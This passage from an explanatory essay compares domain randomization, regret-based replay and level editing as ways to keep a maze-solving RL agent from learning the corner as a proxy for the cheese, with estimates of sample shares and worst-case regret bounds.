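| Characteristic failure | Varying the wrong feature | Overlooking or memorizing the rare mazes | Copying mazes that scored highly by mistake |

Fixing the share of mazes that have the cheese away from the corner is the best choice if the designer already suspects that the cheese's position matters. This method takes the least compute, makes every maze new, and doesn't rely on a regret estimate that could be wrong. However, domain randomization began to succeed at roughly 10%, and some of those mazes are unsolvable, so a careful designer would set a higher share. If the designer varies something else, such as wall density, the share stays at 0.1% and the mouse learns the proxy. Moving the cheese only a little would also fail, since the mouse could learn to search the area around the corner.

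Replaying by regret does not require a guess at the proxy. The first distinguishing maze should appear after about 1,000 draws, or four drawing cycles. If the buffer keeps every such maze, they fill 10% of its places after about 410,000 draws, 13% of the way through the run. The mouse may already strongly favour the corner by then, so it would help to replay the first few heavily. Whether this would work is uncertain, because distinguishing mazes make up only 0.1% of draws, and the lowest share at which Abdel Sadek and colleagues report that all their adaptive methods succeeded in this environment is 1%.

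Editing has the best record at this share, at least with exact regret scores. Even if the program stored only one in 500 of the 1,600 distinguishing mazes it drew, it would still have about three to copy. But a large supply won't help if the regret estimate consistently ranks distinguishing levels below ordinary ones, as it did in Keys and Chests. Mead and colleagues found that such errors get worse as environments grow.

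A designer who is unsure of both the proxy and the regret estimate could combine the methods. For example, 80% of training could use edited and replayed mazes, and the other 20% fresh mazes, half of them with unusual values of every feature the designer can think of. If those features include the position of the cheese, at least about 10% of training will distinguish the goal from the proxy, however poor the regret estimate is. Otherwise, the adversary can still use most of the training to search for the feature the designer missed.

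A mouse that sees its whole maze should lose little robustness. With an ε of 0.05 and a perfect adversary, the limit on its worst-case regret rises from 0.05 to 0.05/0.8, or about 0.063. For an agent that cannot see everything relevant, the Robust PLR bound allows a much larger loss of up to 0.4, and the unusual levels could also lead it to overestimate how common rare situations are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test such a mixture, but their gridworlds could be used to compare it directly with each method on its own.
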